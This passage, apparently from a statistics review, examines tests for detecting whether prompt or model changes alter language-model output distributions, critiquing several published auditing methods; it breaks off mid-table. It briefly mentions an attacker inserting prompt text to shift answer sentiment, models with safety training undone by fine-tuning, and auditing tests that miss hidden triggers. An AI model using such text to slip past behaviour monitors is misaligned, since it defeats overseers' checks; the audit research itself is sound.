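‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ

Prompt Detective uses only cos θ. When a and b have the same length r, the squared MMD equals 2r²(1 − cos θ), so the two statistics carry the same information. If the lengths differ, cosine similarity does not measure that difference.

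The length of a mean embedding can show how varied the answers are. If every embedding has length 1, the squared length of the mean is the average similarity of two answers, so varied answers have a shorter mean. Suppose every answer under prompt A has the embedding (1, 0), while half the embeddings under prompt B point 60° to one side of it and half 60° to the other. The means are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). Their cosine similarity is 1, the same as if nothing had changed, but the squared linear MMD is 0.25.

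Both miss other changes. For example, if each answer's political stance is scored as a number, prompt A could produce −1 and +1 equally often while prompt B always produces 0. The chatbot would take sides at random under prompt A and never under prompt B, but its average score would be 0 under both. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) show in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* that adding the square of the number as a second feature exposes a difference in spread. But a third prompt could produce −0.5 in 80% of answers and +2 in the other 20%, usually leaning mildly one way and occasionally leaning strongly the other. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, the same as for prompt A.

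| Squared MMD from prompt A (−1 or +1) | Always 0 | −0.5 (80%) or +2 (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear kernel | 0 | 0 |
| Features x and x² | 1 | 0 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 0.355 | 0.172 |

Only the Gaussian kernel separates A from both. For the first comparison, its value is calculated from average similarities of 0.568 within A, 1 within B and 0.607 between A and B. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) proves that the second-order polynomial kernel, which Mukherjee used on brand names, misses the same kinds of difference as the kernel in the middle row.

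An instruction can greatly change the spread of real answers. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a base model, which is not trained to follow instructions, continue stories from *The New Yorker*. Its continuations varied in style from story to story about 3.02 times as much as the human originals did. When the researchers preceded the same text with an instruction to continue the story, the ratio fell to 0.70. On two other collections of stories, the instruction made almost no difference.

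Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, instead score each text on single features, such as sentiment or variety of vocabulary, and compare the full distribution of each score with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the shares of texts in the two sets that score below the threshold. It is 0.5 for both comparisons in the table. They consider an attacker who inserts text into a prompt to shift the overall sentiment of the answers while each answer still looks ordinary. The results are easy to interpret because each test concerns a named feature, but someone has to think of the right feature beforehand. Dima and colleagues also combine p-values with Fisher's method, which assumes that the tests are independent, although two features of the same texts are often correlated.

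Prompt Detective loses more information by averaging over questions. If a new instruction moves answers about taxes in one direction and answers about policing equally far in the opposite direction, the overall mean doesn't change. These shifts can't cancel in the statistic of Gao and colleagues, because it adds up a squared MMD for each question.

Averaging also has an advantage, which probably helped the bias audit. If an instruction moves the answers to all five questions by the same amount in the same direction, as a persona might, the squared distance between the overall means is larger relative to chance variation than the sum of the questions' separate squared distances. With a linear kernel and equally varied answers to each question, it is larger by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If the instruction affects only one question, the sum is larger relative to chance variation by the same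 factor. An auditor looking for one consistent slant therefore has some reason to compare means, but one who doesn't know what to expect is better off with a Gaussian kernel and a separate term for each question.

### Which labels can trade places

Prompt Detective collects exactly k answers to every question from each system, so it has to shuffle answers within each question. Shuffling across questions might put seven answers about prayer in one group and three in the other. The actual groups can't differ in subject like this, so the shuffled statistics would be too extreme and could hide a real effect. *AgentProv* likewise shuffles within each of its tool-choice tasks.

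Free shuffling errs in the opposite direction, making p too small, when all the texts in a cluster carry the same label. Suppose the auditor cuts each answer into sentences to get more data. All the sentences of an answer come from one prompt, and they resemble each other because they continue one train of thought. In the four-text example, the numbers 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, 4, 4, 5 gave p = 0.029. The calculation would give the same p if they were the sentences of just two answers, one from each prompt, even though two answers can differ that much by chance when the prompts are identical. Shuffling whole answers leaves only two possible groupings, and both have the same statistic, so p = 1.

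*Permutation inference for the general linear model*, written for brain imaging, calls these two schemes within-block and whole-block exchangeability. A study of prompts may need both, keeping the sentences of each answer together and swapping labels between whole answers to the same question. *Multi-level block permutation* extends the method to such nested data and reports that it controls false positives even under strong dependence, but loses some power.

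How much harm does it do to ignore the clusters? The usual yardstick in survey statistics is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. With 50 answers per prompt, 20 sentences per answer and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 1,000 sentences are equivalent to about 345 independent ones. A test that compares the average of one feature and treats the sentences as independent then rejects a true null hypothesis about 25% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. The MMD has no such simple formula, but the mechanism is the same. Its "unbiased" estimate also becomes too high, because the averages within each sample include pairs of sentences from the same answer, which are more alike than independent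 sentences would be.

Answers can also depend on each other if an auditor asks all the questions in one long conversation, because each answer may echo the last few. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014) lists text among the kinds of data that break the assumption of independence, and warns that ordinary permutation then fails. The wild bootstrap instead leaves the observations in order. In each round, the computer gives every observation a random weight, with similar weights for neighbours, and multiplies each pair's contribution to the statistic by the two weights. This preserves the dependence between neighbours, but it works only for large samples in which the dependence fades with distance. A chatbot can refer back to its first answer at any time, so starting a new conversation for each question is safer.

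Even correct shuffling within questions supports a conclusion only about those questions. To generalise from five political questions to political questions at large, the auditor would have to treat each question as a unit and swap the labels of all its answers together. Five questions allow 32 such swaps, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The bias audit therefore couldn't have rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level this way, however many answers it collected. It would have needed at least six questions, and many more would be sensible.

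### Sentences from 3,023 stories

*Narrative Flattening* uses the sentence as its unit of comparison. Li and colleagues cut human stories at four points and had four successive versions of OLMo 32B, an open model, write the rest. They gave each sentence a 768-number style embedding, trained to ignore content, and drew up to 1,000 sentences from each group. They computed the unbiased estimate of squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the median bandwidth. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the squared MMD between human and model style was 0.25 for the base model, 0.41 after the first stage of further training, and 0.53 and 0.52 after the next two.

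The researchers report confidence intervals for these figures, not a permutation test. They computed the intervals by resampling individual sentences, although they resampled whole stories for most of their other measures, including the variation in style across stories. They acknowledge that sentences from the same story are not independent, and that the MMD intervals therefore describe the pool of sentences and not the population of stories. This means the intervals are probably too narrow.

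How much too narrow the interval is depends on the collection. If 1,000 sentences are drawn evenly from the 3,023 *New Yorker* stories, each shares its story with 0.3 others on average, so with ρ = 0.1 the design effect is only 1.03. With the 100 stories from StoryStar, a public website, each sentence shares its story with about ten others. The design effect is then 2.0, and a correct interval for an average is about 40% wider. This doesn't cast doubt on the rise from 0.25 to 0.52 on *The New Yorker*, but it might cast doubt on a small difference between two versions of the model on StoryStar.

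Computing a p-value for the same data would require shuffling the labels in a way that matches the study's design. At any one cut point, each story has one human ending and five from a given model. For each story separately, one could randomly choose which of the six endings to label human, giving all the sentences in an ending the same label.

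## Perturbed prompts: testing on similarities between answers

Distribution-based perturbation analysis tests whether a change to a prompt (a perturbation) changes a model's answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar introduced it in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) and revised it in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). The test uses similarity scores between answers, so it matters that scores involving the same answer depend on each other, much as sentences from one story do.

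### The procedure

The 2025 version has five steps:

1. Draw k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one, and embed them all.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of original answers, which gives k(k − 1)/2 scores.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every original answer to every altered answer, which gives k² scores.
4. Measure how much the two distributions of scores differ. The result, ω, is the effect size.
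5. Pool the 2k answers, pick k at random to play the part of the originals, and recompute both lists and ω. Repeat this many times and compute the p-value as in the ordinary permutation test, including the "+1".

Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for ω. It averages the two distributions into a mixture M, then averages their Kullback–Leibler divergences from M. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from M is the average of log(P/M) over scores drawn from P. With natural logarithms, ω runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. For example, if every score among the originals is 1, and half the scores across the prompts are 1 and half are 0, ω is 0.22.

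Cosine similarities rarely repeat exactly, so two lists of raw scores would hardly overlap and ω would always be near its maximum. The software therefore has to group the scores into bins, but neither paper gives the number of bins, and finer bins raise ω. Chance also raises ω, because it can't be negative and two finite lists always differ a little. In the main results of the 2025 paper, nonsignificant values ran from 0.12 to 0.28 and significant ones from 0.24 to 0.41, so an ω of 0.2 may mean no change.

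Rauba and colleagues reduce each pair of embeddings to one similarity score because estimating a distribution in hundreds of dimensions would take far too many answers. MMD also avoids estimating that distribution because it needs only pairwise similarities, so this is not a reason to prefer their test.

### Shuffling answers or shuffling scores

The main text of the 2024 version instead permutes the two lists of scores, assuming only "exchangeability in the similarity space", although its appendix describes pooling the answers. The 2025 version shuffles the answers and explains that the scores are correlated.

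For example, suppose we sample 20 answers per prompt, and 39 of the 40 closely resemble each other, while the remaining one, perhaps a refusal, has a low similarity to all the others. If both prompts have the same output distribution, this odd answer was equally likely to appear in either set.

| Set with the odd answer | Low scores among originals | Low scores across | p, shuffling scores | p, shuffling answers |
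|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 of 190 | 20 of 400 | about 0.03 | 1 |
| Altered | 0 of 190 | 20 of 400 | 0.0004 | 0.5 |

Shuffling the scores rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level in both cases, because it treats the 20 or 39 low scores as independent when they all come from one answer. Shuffling the answers moves the odd answer and all its scores together, so the observed result is not unusual among the shuffled ones.

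Statisticians can also avoid the problem by using only scores that share no answer, but this discards most of the data. Thirty original answers give 435 scores among themselves. If the test also uses ten scores across the prompts, it can use at most ten of those 435 without repeating an answer. Betken, Marjanovic and Proksch (2024), in *A two-sample test based on averaged Wilcoxon rank sums over interpoint distances*, recover much of the lost power by averaging a rank statistic over all such selections, and derive its variance accounting for the dependence.

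It is unclear which shuffle produced the 2024 results. Rauba and colleagues' poster for the 2025 paper gives p-values for eight comparisons between models, all of which match the 2024 table to two decimals. Either the software shuffled answers from the start, or Rauba and colleagues reused the old numbers in the later paper.

### What the test leaves out

The squared MMD combines three average similarities, and its formula can be regrouped into two gaps:

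MMD² = (average within original − average across) + (average within altered − average across)

Distribution-based perturbation analysis looks only at the scores behind the first gap. It never compares two altered answers with each other.

Suppose the original prompt makes a model answer "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the altered prompt makes it always answer "yes". Two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two original answers match with probability ½, and so do an original and an altered answer. The two distributions of scores are therefore identical, even though the altered prompt has eliminated "no". Only comparing altered answers with each other would reveal the change, because they always match.

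The table gives p-values for 20 answers per prompt, with the mixed set split ten to ten, calculated over all possible regroupings.

| Prompt treated as the original | Matches within original | Matches across | p, score distributions | p, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed answers | 47% | 50% | 0.72 | 0.0004 |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 50% | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

The result depends entirely on which prompt the experimenter calls the original. An instruction that makes a model settle on one of several answers it used to give, such as an instruction to be decisive, could produce a result close to the first row. Running the test in both directions, with a correction for testing twice, would help.

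A theorem from *Reducing multidimensional two-sample data to one-dimensional interpoint comparisons* (Maa, Pearl and Bartoszyński, 1996) shows why all three sets of scores matter. Under mild conditions, two distributions are equal exactly when the distances within the first, within the second and between the two all have the same distribution. The proof is short for texts. Let p and q be the probabilities of a given text under the two prompts. Two answers are identical with probability Σp² within the first prompt, Σq² within the second and Σpq across them. If these three are equal, then Σ(p − q)² = Σp² + Σq² − 2Σpq = 0, so p and q are equal for every text. *Extending Characterizations of Multivariate Laws via Distance Distributions* (Betken, Marjanovic and Proksch, 2025) uses the same combination for continuous data, with "very close" in place of "identical", and extends the theorem to more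 kinds of distance.

The rank test of 2024 also omits distances within the second sample. The paper cites the theorem to argue that if distances within the first sample differ in distribution from distances between the two samples, that is enough to reject equality. This is correct, but the prompts' output distributions can differ even when those distances have the same distribution. For example, this happens if the first prompt gives stances spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the second gives stances spread evenly from 0 to 1.

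Keeping the whole distribution of similarity scores has an advantage over MMD only when the MMD's kernel compares average embeddings, as cosine similarity does. Suppose each prompt produces two equally common types of answer. Answers of the same type have a cosine similarity of 1, answers of different types from the same prompt have 0.4, and answers from different prompts always have 0.7. The average similarity is then 0.7 within each prompt and between the two, so an MMD with cosine similarity as its kernel is zero. The distributions of scores don't overlap, because two answers to the original prompt always score 1 or 0.4, while answers from different prompts always score 0.7. But an MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the median bandwidth also detects this difference, with a squared value of 0.155.

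### Roles in front of a medical question

In their main prompt experiment, Rauba and colleagues put "Act as" and a role in front of a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles (doctor, nurse, medical practitioner and medical supervisor) to leave the answers unchanged. The other four roles were a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The 2024 version used only GPT-3.5, and the 2025 version used nine models.

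| Model | Medical roles, ω | Significant | Other roles, ω | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.20–0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0.15–0.32 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.17–0.21 | 0 of 4 | 0.24–0.33 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.20–0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0.19–0.36 | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-2 | 0.19–0.33 | 2 of 4 | 0.17–0.27 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.17–0.41 | 3 of 4 | 0.14–0.23 | 0 of 4 |
| SmolLM 135M | 0.13–0.29 | 1 of 4 | 0.12–0.28 | 1 of 4 |
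| Phi-3-mini | 0.16–0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0.20–0.24 | 0 of 4 |
| MagicPrompt | 0.13–0.26 | 0 of 4 | 0.17–0.25 | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20–0.31 | 1 of 4 | 0.20–0.37 | 1 of 4 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust because only the larger models' answers follow the expected pattern. But Llama-3.1 8B, which they class as small, follows it as well as GPT-3.5 does. Eighteen of the 72 comparisons are significant at the 0.05 level, while about four would be expected if no role had any effect. They recommend dividing the significance level by the number of tests but don't do so here. At 0.05/72, or 0.0007, at most two results are significant, both for the comedian role. Neither version gives k for this experiment, so readers can't tell how large an effect the test could have missed.

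The test based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence probably missed several roles that changed the answers. Only the reviewer and the child were significant with that divergence. In an appendix, they tried other measures, and with an energy distance all eight roles were significant, including the medical ones. The energy distance was 0.01 for the doctor and 0.14 for the child, whereas ω was 0.20 and 0.31. The medical roles changed the answers, though far less than the child role did. This difference is less clear in ω because chance alone keeps ω well above zero.

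Another appendix reports results with three alternatives to the embedding model, OpenAI's ada-002. With each alternative, all eight roles were significant, some with an ω of only 0.02 or 0.03. The ada-002 results, copied from the GPT-3.5 row above, include ω values of 0.24 that were not significant. An ω of 0.02 can be significant only if chance produced much smaller values than it did with ada-002. The new runs may have used more answers or different bins, so the extra detections don't necessarily come from better embeddings.

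The effect of a role also faded as the question grew longer. With prompts of 100 to 700 tokens, the four non-medical roles had a significant effect in 18 of 28 comparisons. At 800 and 900 tokens, none of the eight roles did. A single added line may matter less in a long prompt, but the test may also have lost power if longer prompts made the answers more varied.

### Changing one word

A related method by the same researchers does compare the altered answers with one another. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace one word of a prompt at a time with a near-synonym. Their code draws 40 answers per prompt at temperature 1, embeds them with ada-002, and shuffles the embeddings 500 times. The statistic is an energy distance that uses one minus the cosine similarity as the distance between two answers. For embeddings of length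 1, this equals the squared distance between the average embeddings. The test would therefore detect the switch to "always yes" but miss the example with similarities of 1, 0.4 and 0.7.

They tested the method on a patient's case notes. None of the five most influential words had a significant effect, which they take to confirm that the model is stable. But the method averages the p-values over all the synonyms tried for a word, and an average of p-values is not a p-value. If the null hypothesis is true and the tests are independent, the average over three synonyms, the number in the examples they list, falls below 0.05 only about once in 1,800 times, so the test could easily miss a real effect.

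### "False positives" that are not errors of the test

In the 2025 paper, Rauba and colleagues also asked models for advice on preventing heart disease, based on a patient's age, cholesterol and other details. Control changes, such as a new name, should not have affected the advice, while target changes, such as a cholesterol level that moved the patient into another risk group, should have. The researchers counted how often p fell below a threshold, and called this the false positive rate for control changes and the true positive rate for target changes.

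These rates depend on both the model and the test. A lay summary by Rauba and colleagues defines a false positive as a model responding differently when it should not. The test is not wrong to detect such a response, because a new name can change the output distribution. The sample answers call the patient "John" throughout, so renaming him changes the text of almost every answer even if the advice stays the same. Neither version reports a negative control or the test's power against a known difference, so the only assurance about the test's own false positives is the mathematical guarantee for shuffling answers.

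The models scored low on area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of target from control changes. Mistral 7B scored 0.65, Phi-3-mini 0.56 and MagicPrompt 0.43, which the paper presents as its best, middle and worst cases. With the threshold set to flag 5% of control changes, the test flagged 23% of target changes for Mistral and 4% for GPT-3.5. The cholesterol level may have had no effect on GPT-3.5's advice, or the test may have been too weak to detect one.

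### Changing the model instead of the prompt

The same procedure can hold the prompt fixed and compare two models. Rauba and colleagues took GPT-4's answers as the originals and obtained these averages:

| Model compared with GPT-4 | ω | p |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| SmolLM 135M | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| MagicPrompt | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.23 | 0.28 |
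| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.19 | 0.67 |

They read a low ω as a sign that a model is aligned with GPT-4, and count only Llama and SmolLM as significantly different. But GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems very unlikely to answer questions like GPT-4. Gao and colleagues' Hamming test distinguished models from different families every time, although it used 25 prompts with ten completions each.

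Averaging the p-values again explains part of this. By default, Rauba and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the mean. If the five runs used fresh answers and the null hypothesis were true, their p-values would average about 0.5. An average as low as GPT-2's 0.10 would occur about 0.03% of the time, one as low as GPT-3.5's 0.24 about 2% of the time, and one as low as Phi-3-mini's 0.28 about 4% of the time. So if the runs did use fresh answers, five of the eight models differ from GPT-4 at the 0.05 level, rather than two.

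## Paraphrased questions: detectable differences that do not matter

Two prompts can produce output distributions that differ in ways that do not matter. A model uses the whole prompt to score each next token, so even an added comma shifts the scores slightly. Two different prompts would produce exactly equal distributions only by coincidence, so the null hypothesis is nearly always false. As Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, a test of exact equality will then eventually reject as the sample grows.

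### Finding a difference of two percentage points

Suppose a model answers "yes" 50% of the time under prompt A and 52% under prompt B. With n answers per prompt, the difference between the observed shares of "yes" answers has a standard deviation of √((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48)/n).

| Answers per prompt | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of rejecting at the 0.05 level |
|---|---|---|
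| 100 | 7.1 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 81% |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | nearly 100% |

Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 9,800 answers per prompt. If the kernel is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is 0.0008, a hundredth of the 0.08 in the earlier example of 70% against 50%. About 90 answers per prompt would be enough to detect that larger difference.

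The true difference is two points in every row, so a tiny p-value may reflect a large sample rather than a large effect. Two points hardly matter in casual conversation, but they would change about 20,000 decisions in a system that screens a million applications.

*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, illustrates the difference between detecting an effect and showing that it matters. Rewording the grading prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.013. Once the analysis treated models from the same company as related, the study could no longer call the effect practically meaningful on two of the tasks.

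### A statistician with and without dots

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm report this problem with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025). They asked it "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and then asked again with "R.A." in place of "RA". With 168,700 answers to each question, the share of "yes" was 87.0% without the dots and 94.8% with them, and the p-value was practically zero. When they compared the undotted question with itself, large samples did not make small p-values more common.

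Acharyya and colleagues call such a rejection statistically but not operationally significant. That description fits the change to the prompt better than the change in the answers. A gap of 7.8 points can be detected 80% of the time with only about 210 answers per question, and anyone using these questions to measure the model's opinion of Fisher would get noticeably different figures. The dots may not be the only cause of the gap, because the caption of the figure that shows the result gives the dotted question as "Was he a great man?", which also changes the ending.

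### Comparing a prompt with a set of rewordings

As a remedy, Acharyya and colleagues propose a composite null hypothesis, which allows several distributions instead of one. The user lists rewordings that should make no difference. The null hypothesis is that the new prompt has the same output distribution as at least one prompt on the list.

For yes-or-no answers, an output distribution is a single number, the probability of "yes". The analysis treats every value between the lowest probability on the list, a, and the highest, b, as acceptable. The test then works as follows:

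1. Ask a few of the listed rewordings to get rough estimates of a and b.
2. Use the estimates to choose how many rewordings to sample (m), how many answers to collect for each (r), and a threshold ε, all within a fixed budget.
3. Draw m rewordings at random, and collect r answers to each and r answers to the new prompt.
4. Find the rewording whose share of "yes" is closest to the new prompt's share. Reject if the gap between them exceeds ε.

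For large enough r, they prove that

false positive rate ≤ (1 − (ε − √(log r / r)) / (b − a))ᵐ + 2m/√r

The bound covers the worst case, an acceptable prompt whose probability lies at the edge of the range. If the rewordings' probabilities are spread evenly between a and b, a random one falls within ε of that edge with probability ε/(b − a), so the probability that none of the m rewordings does is (1 − ε/(b − a))ᵐ. The square root and the last term allow for errors in the observed shares. They become small only if r grows faster than m², so the test takes a lot of computation.

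The proof assumes that the sampled rewordings are independent of the new prompt and that their probabilities are spread evenly. Acharyya and colleagues admit that a histogram of their own rewordings contradicts the second assumption. If the spread were so uneven that only 5% of rewordings gave a probability within ε of an acceptable new prompt's, 26 random draws would all fall outside that range 26% of the time. A further assumption, that the new prompt's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, affects only the average power, which the method uses to choose m, r and ε.

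Each rewording in the experiment combined a title ("Prof.", "Professor" or none), one of several spellings of Fisher's name, "was a" or "worked as a", and "statistician" or "biostatistician". Every version ended with "Was he a great man?", and a system prompt limited the model to "yes" or "no". In one run with a budget of five million answers, the estimated range for the probability of "yes" was 0.898 to 1, and the procedure set the number of rewordings to 26, the answers per rewording to 192,307 and the threshold to 0.085. The test then reliably rejects only if the new prompt's probability of "yes" is below about 0.81.

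For those values the bound is 0.119, slightly above the chosen level of 0.10, likely because the printed algorithm checks 2m/r where the theorem has 2m/√r. The actual false positive rate is probably much lower, since the bound was loose in simulations.

The composite test rejected the dotted question far less often. It had high power when "eugenicist" replaced "statistician", but needed a larger budget to detect "geneticist", which changed the answers less. The smallest budget that met the requirement for a valid test was two million answers, so some of the power at smaller budgets may come from extra false positives. Generating more than 20 million one-word answers took about 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $200. Paragraph-length answers from a commercial model would cost far more.

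### Free-text answers

The method does not extend directly to paragraphs, because a distribution over paragraphs is not a single number. To show that the problem arises there too, Acharyya and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, describe why Fisher was a great statistician. They wrote "RA" in one prompt and "R.A." in another, and replaced "statistician" with "geneticist" and "eugenicist" in two more. They embedded 1,000 answers to each prompt. Then, 1,000 times, they drew 100 of the answers to each prompt and compared every pair of prompts with a test based on the energy distance.

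The test rejected equality for "RA" and "R.A." more often than the researchers considered desirable. It compared one prompt with one other under the ordinary null hypothesis, so the experiment demonstrates the problem but does not test the remedy. All 1,000 repetitions also drew on the same pools of answers, so any chance difference between two pools made rejection more likely in every repetition. Comparing the first pool of answers to the "RA" prompt with a second pool from the same prompt would show how much of the effect comes from such chance differences.

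### Treating each rewording as one observation

In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026), Helm and Priebe, two of the three researchers, later studied simulated market research, in which a model plays many shoppers and says whether each would buy a product. They wrote 50 versions of a customer's remark about wanting sneakers, split them in half, and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half. Both halves describe the same product, but two standard tests found a preference at the 0.05 level in more than 80% of trials.

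The standard tests treat the shoppers as independent, but an appealing wording moves many of them in the same direction, much as sentences from one answer resemble each other. Helm and Priebe first average over all shoppers, which leaves one difference between the two messages for each pair of rewordings. They then randomly flip the signs of these differences to see how large the overall average gets by chance. On ten Mistral and Qwen models, this test avoided the standard tests' inflated false positive rate.

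They also report that 20 rewordings with 5 answers each gave much more power than 5 rewordings with 20 answers each. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of using more rewordings. With only five rewordings, as with the five questions in the bias audit, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so the test can reject at the 0.05 level only through luck in the random flips, however many answers each rewording has.

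The same idea would work for free text with an MMD. An experimenter could write several versions of each instruction, pool the answers, and shuffle the instruction labels across versions, keeping all answers to one version together. Rejecting at the 0.05 level would take at least four versions of each instruction, just as the ordinary test needs at least four texts per prompt. A rejection would be evidence that the two instructions differ by more than the choice of wording explains. The composite test instead checks whether a single new prompt matches *any* acceptable wording.

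### Stating a tolerance and testing as answers arrive

An auditor can also set the largest acceptable difference, ε, directly, without a list of rewordings. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., ICLR 2025) does this to compare an original model with a changed one, but the same test could compare two prompts. A scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, and the null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions of scores is at most ε.

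Like the MMD, the distance is the largest gap between a function's average values under the two distributions. The functions here are small neural networks instead of combinations of kernel features, and their values must stay between −q and q, where q is less than ½.

The test is sequential, so the auditor can check the result after every answer and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It keeps a running score that starts at 1:

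1. Send the next prompt to both models and rate both answers.
2. Apply the current network φ to the two ratings, b for the original and b′ for the changed model, and multiply the running score by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).
3. Reject the null hypothesis if the running score reaches 20, for a false positive rate of 0.05.
4. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the ratings so far to make such factors as large as possible, and go on to the next prompt.

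Under the null hypothesis, the numerator in step 2 averages at most 1 + ε, because no permitted network has a gap larger than ε. Since exp(ε) is at least 1 + ε, the factor averages at most 1. The running score therefore has the same property as the e-values in the endpoint monitor, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the factors are typically about 1.03, the score reaches 20 after roughly 100 prompts. The network must be trained only on earlier prompts, because otherwise the bet could depend on the result it is meant to predict.

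Ordinary tests do not control the false alarm rate when they are repeated as new data arrive. Richter and colleagues repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after each new batch of answers from unchanged models. It raised false alarms in 8.3%, 0% and 8.3% of runs for three models, compared with 4.2%, 0% and 0% for their own test. But each model had only 24 runs, so 8.3% is two runs. *Who Drifted* (2026) gives much stronger evidence. On two datasets without any change, a standard test repeated after every observation raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of streams.

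The researchers used the test with a tolerance of zero to look for changes in toxicity in three models whose safety training they had undone by fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs, each using up to 2,000 answers.

They then fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3, each on a different set of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics or translation. The test's tolerance ranged from 0.0038, the distance produced by changing the original model's temperature and other sampling settings, to 0.076, the distance between the original and a version trained to refuse less. At low tolerances, the test flagged all five fine-tuned models every time, but it flagged each model less often as the tolerance approached that model's estimated distance from the original. The model fine-tuned on a set that included stereotype detection and turning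 code into text became more toxic than the version trained to refuse less.

For translation, the tolerance came from adding worked examples to the prompt. This raised Llama 3 8B's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177, and corresponded to a distance of 0.0072. With this tolerance, the test found a difference between Llama 3 and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

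The same procedure gave a very different result for larger models. Worked examples raised the score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, and the tolerance became 0.0604. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, and the test did not flag it in any of ten runs of up to 600 samples.

The method requires the original model to answer every new prompt. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* by comparing new texts with a stored sample. Their guarantee is about the average time until a false alarm. It holds strictly only for a large stored sample, although 30 texts were enough in their experiments.

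### Choosing the rewordings or the tolerance

Both remedies leave the user to decide which differences matter. Listing rewordings lets the user say in plain language what should count as the same question, but if the list is too narrow, the test will still reject harmless changes. Even one entry that doesn't belong can seriously weaken the test, because the test uses the nearest match. For example, adding the "eugenicist" question would make the test accept that question, along with prompts whose probability of "yes" lies anywhere between it and the others.

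Even sensible lists contain debatable entries. Acharyya and colleagues count "biostatistician" as equivalent to "statistician", although these are different jobs. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model paraphrased prompts for grading answers, and human annotators rated how closely each pair of prompts matched in the evaluation they requested, giving an average of 76 out of 100. The study also cites an average embedding similarity of 0.93 as evidence that the paraphrases kept their meaning, but a sentence and its negation can score just as high.

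*Compared to What?* (2026) likens choosing harmless rewordings to choosing a control condition in an experiment. In its main method, a model paraphrases the original prompt, changing about the same share of tokens as the edit under study. A simpler alternative, the kind of control the clone experiment lacked, is to put a fixed, irrelevant sentence before the prompt.

Setting a tolerance doesn't require foreseeing particular wordings, but its size is hard to interpret. If a model's behaviour changes completely in a share s of its answers and stays the same in the rest, the distance is at most 2qs, which is less than s. A model that becomes abusive in one answer out of fourteen therefore falls within a tolerance of 0.076. Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as hidden triggers.

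The tolerance also depends on how the auditor estimates it. The estimated distance between Llama 3 and some of its altered versions grew as the network used to estimate it trained on more data, and was still growing when the data ran out. So a tolerance measured with one amount of data may be too strict or too lax for a test that uses a different amount.

A tolerance based on a familiar change is easier to explain, but that change may not be small. In the experiment with the larger models, adding worked examples improved the BLEU score by 52%. Anyone who assumed that prompting makes little difference would have set a tolerance too wide to detect an improvement of that size. The effect of worked examples may also be what an experimenter comparing prompts wants to detect.

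### Why a failure to reject does not show equivalence

Someone who wants to replace a prompt with a cheaper or shorter one hopes to find no difference. A high p-value can't establish this, because small samples can produce high p-values even when the difference is large. An equivalence test instead takes as its null hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as a margin chosen beforehand, so rejecting the null is evidence that the difference is smaller than that margin.

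For two shares of "yes", the usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 0.05 level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The table assumes observed shares of 50% and 52% and a margin of 5 points in either direction.

| Answers per prompt | p-value for equality | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Evidence of a difference | Evidence of equivalence |
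|---|---|---|---|---|
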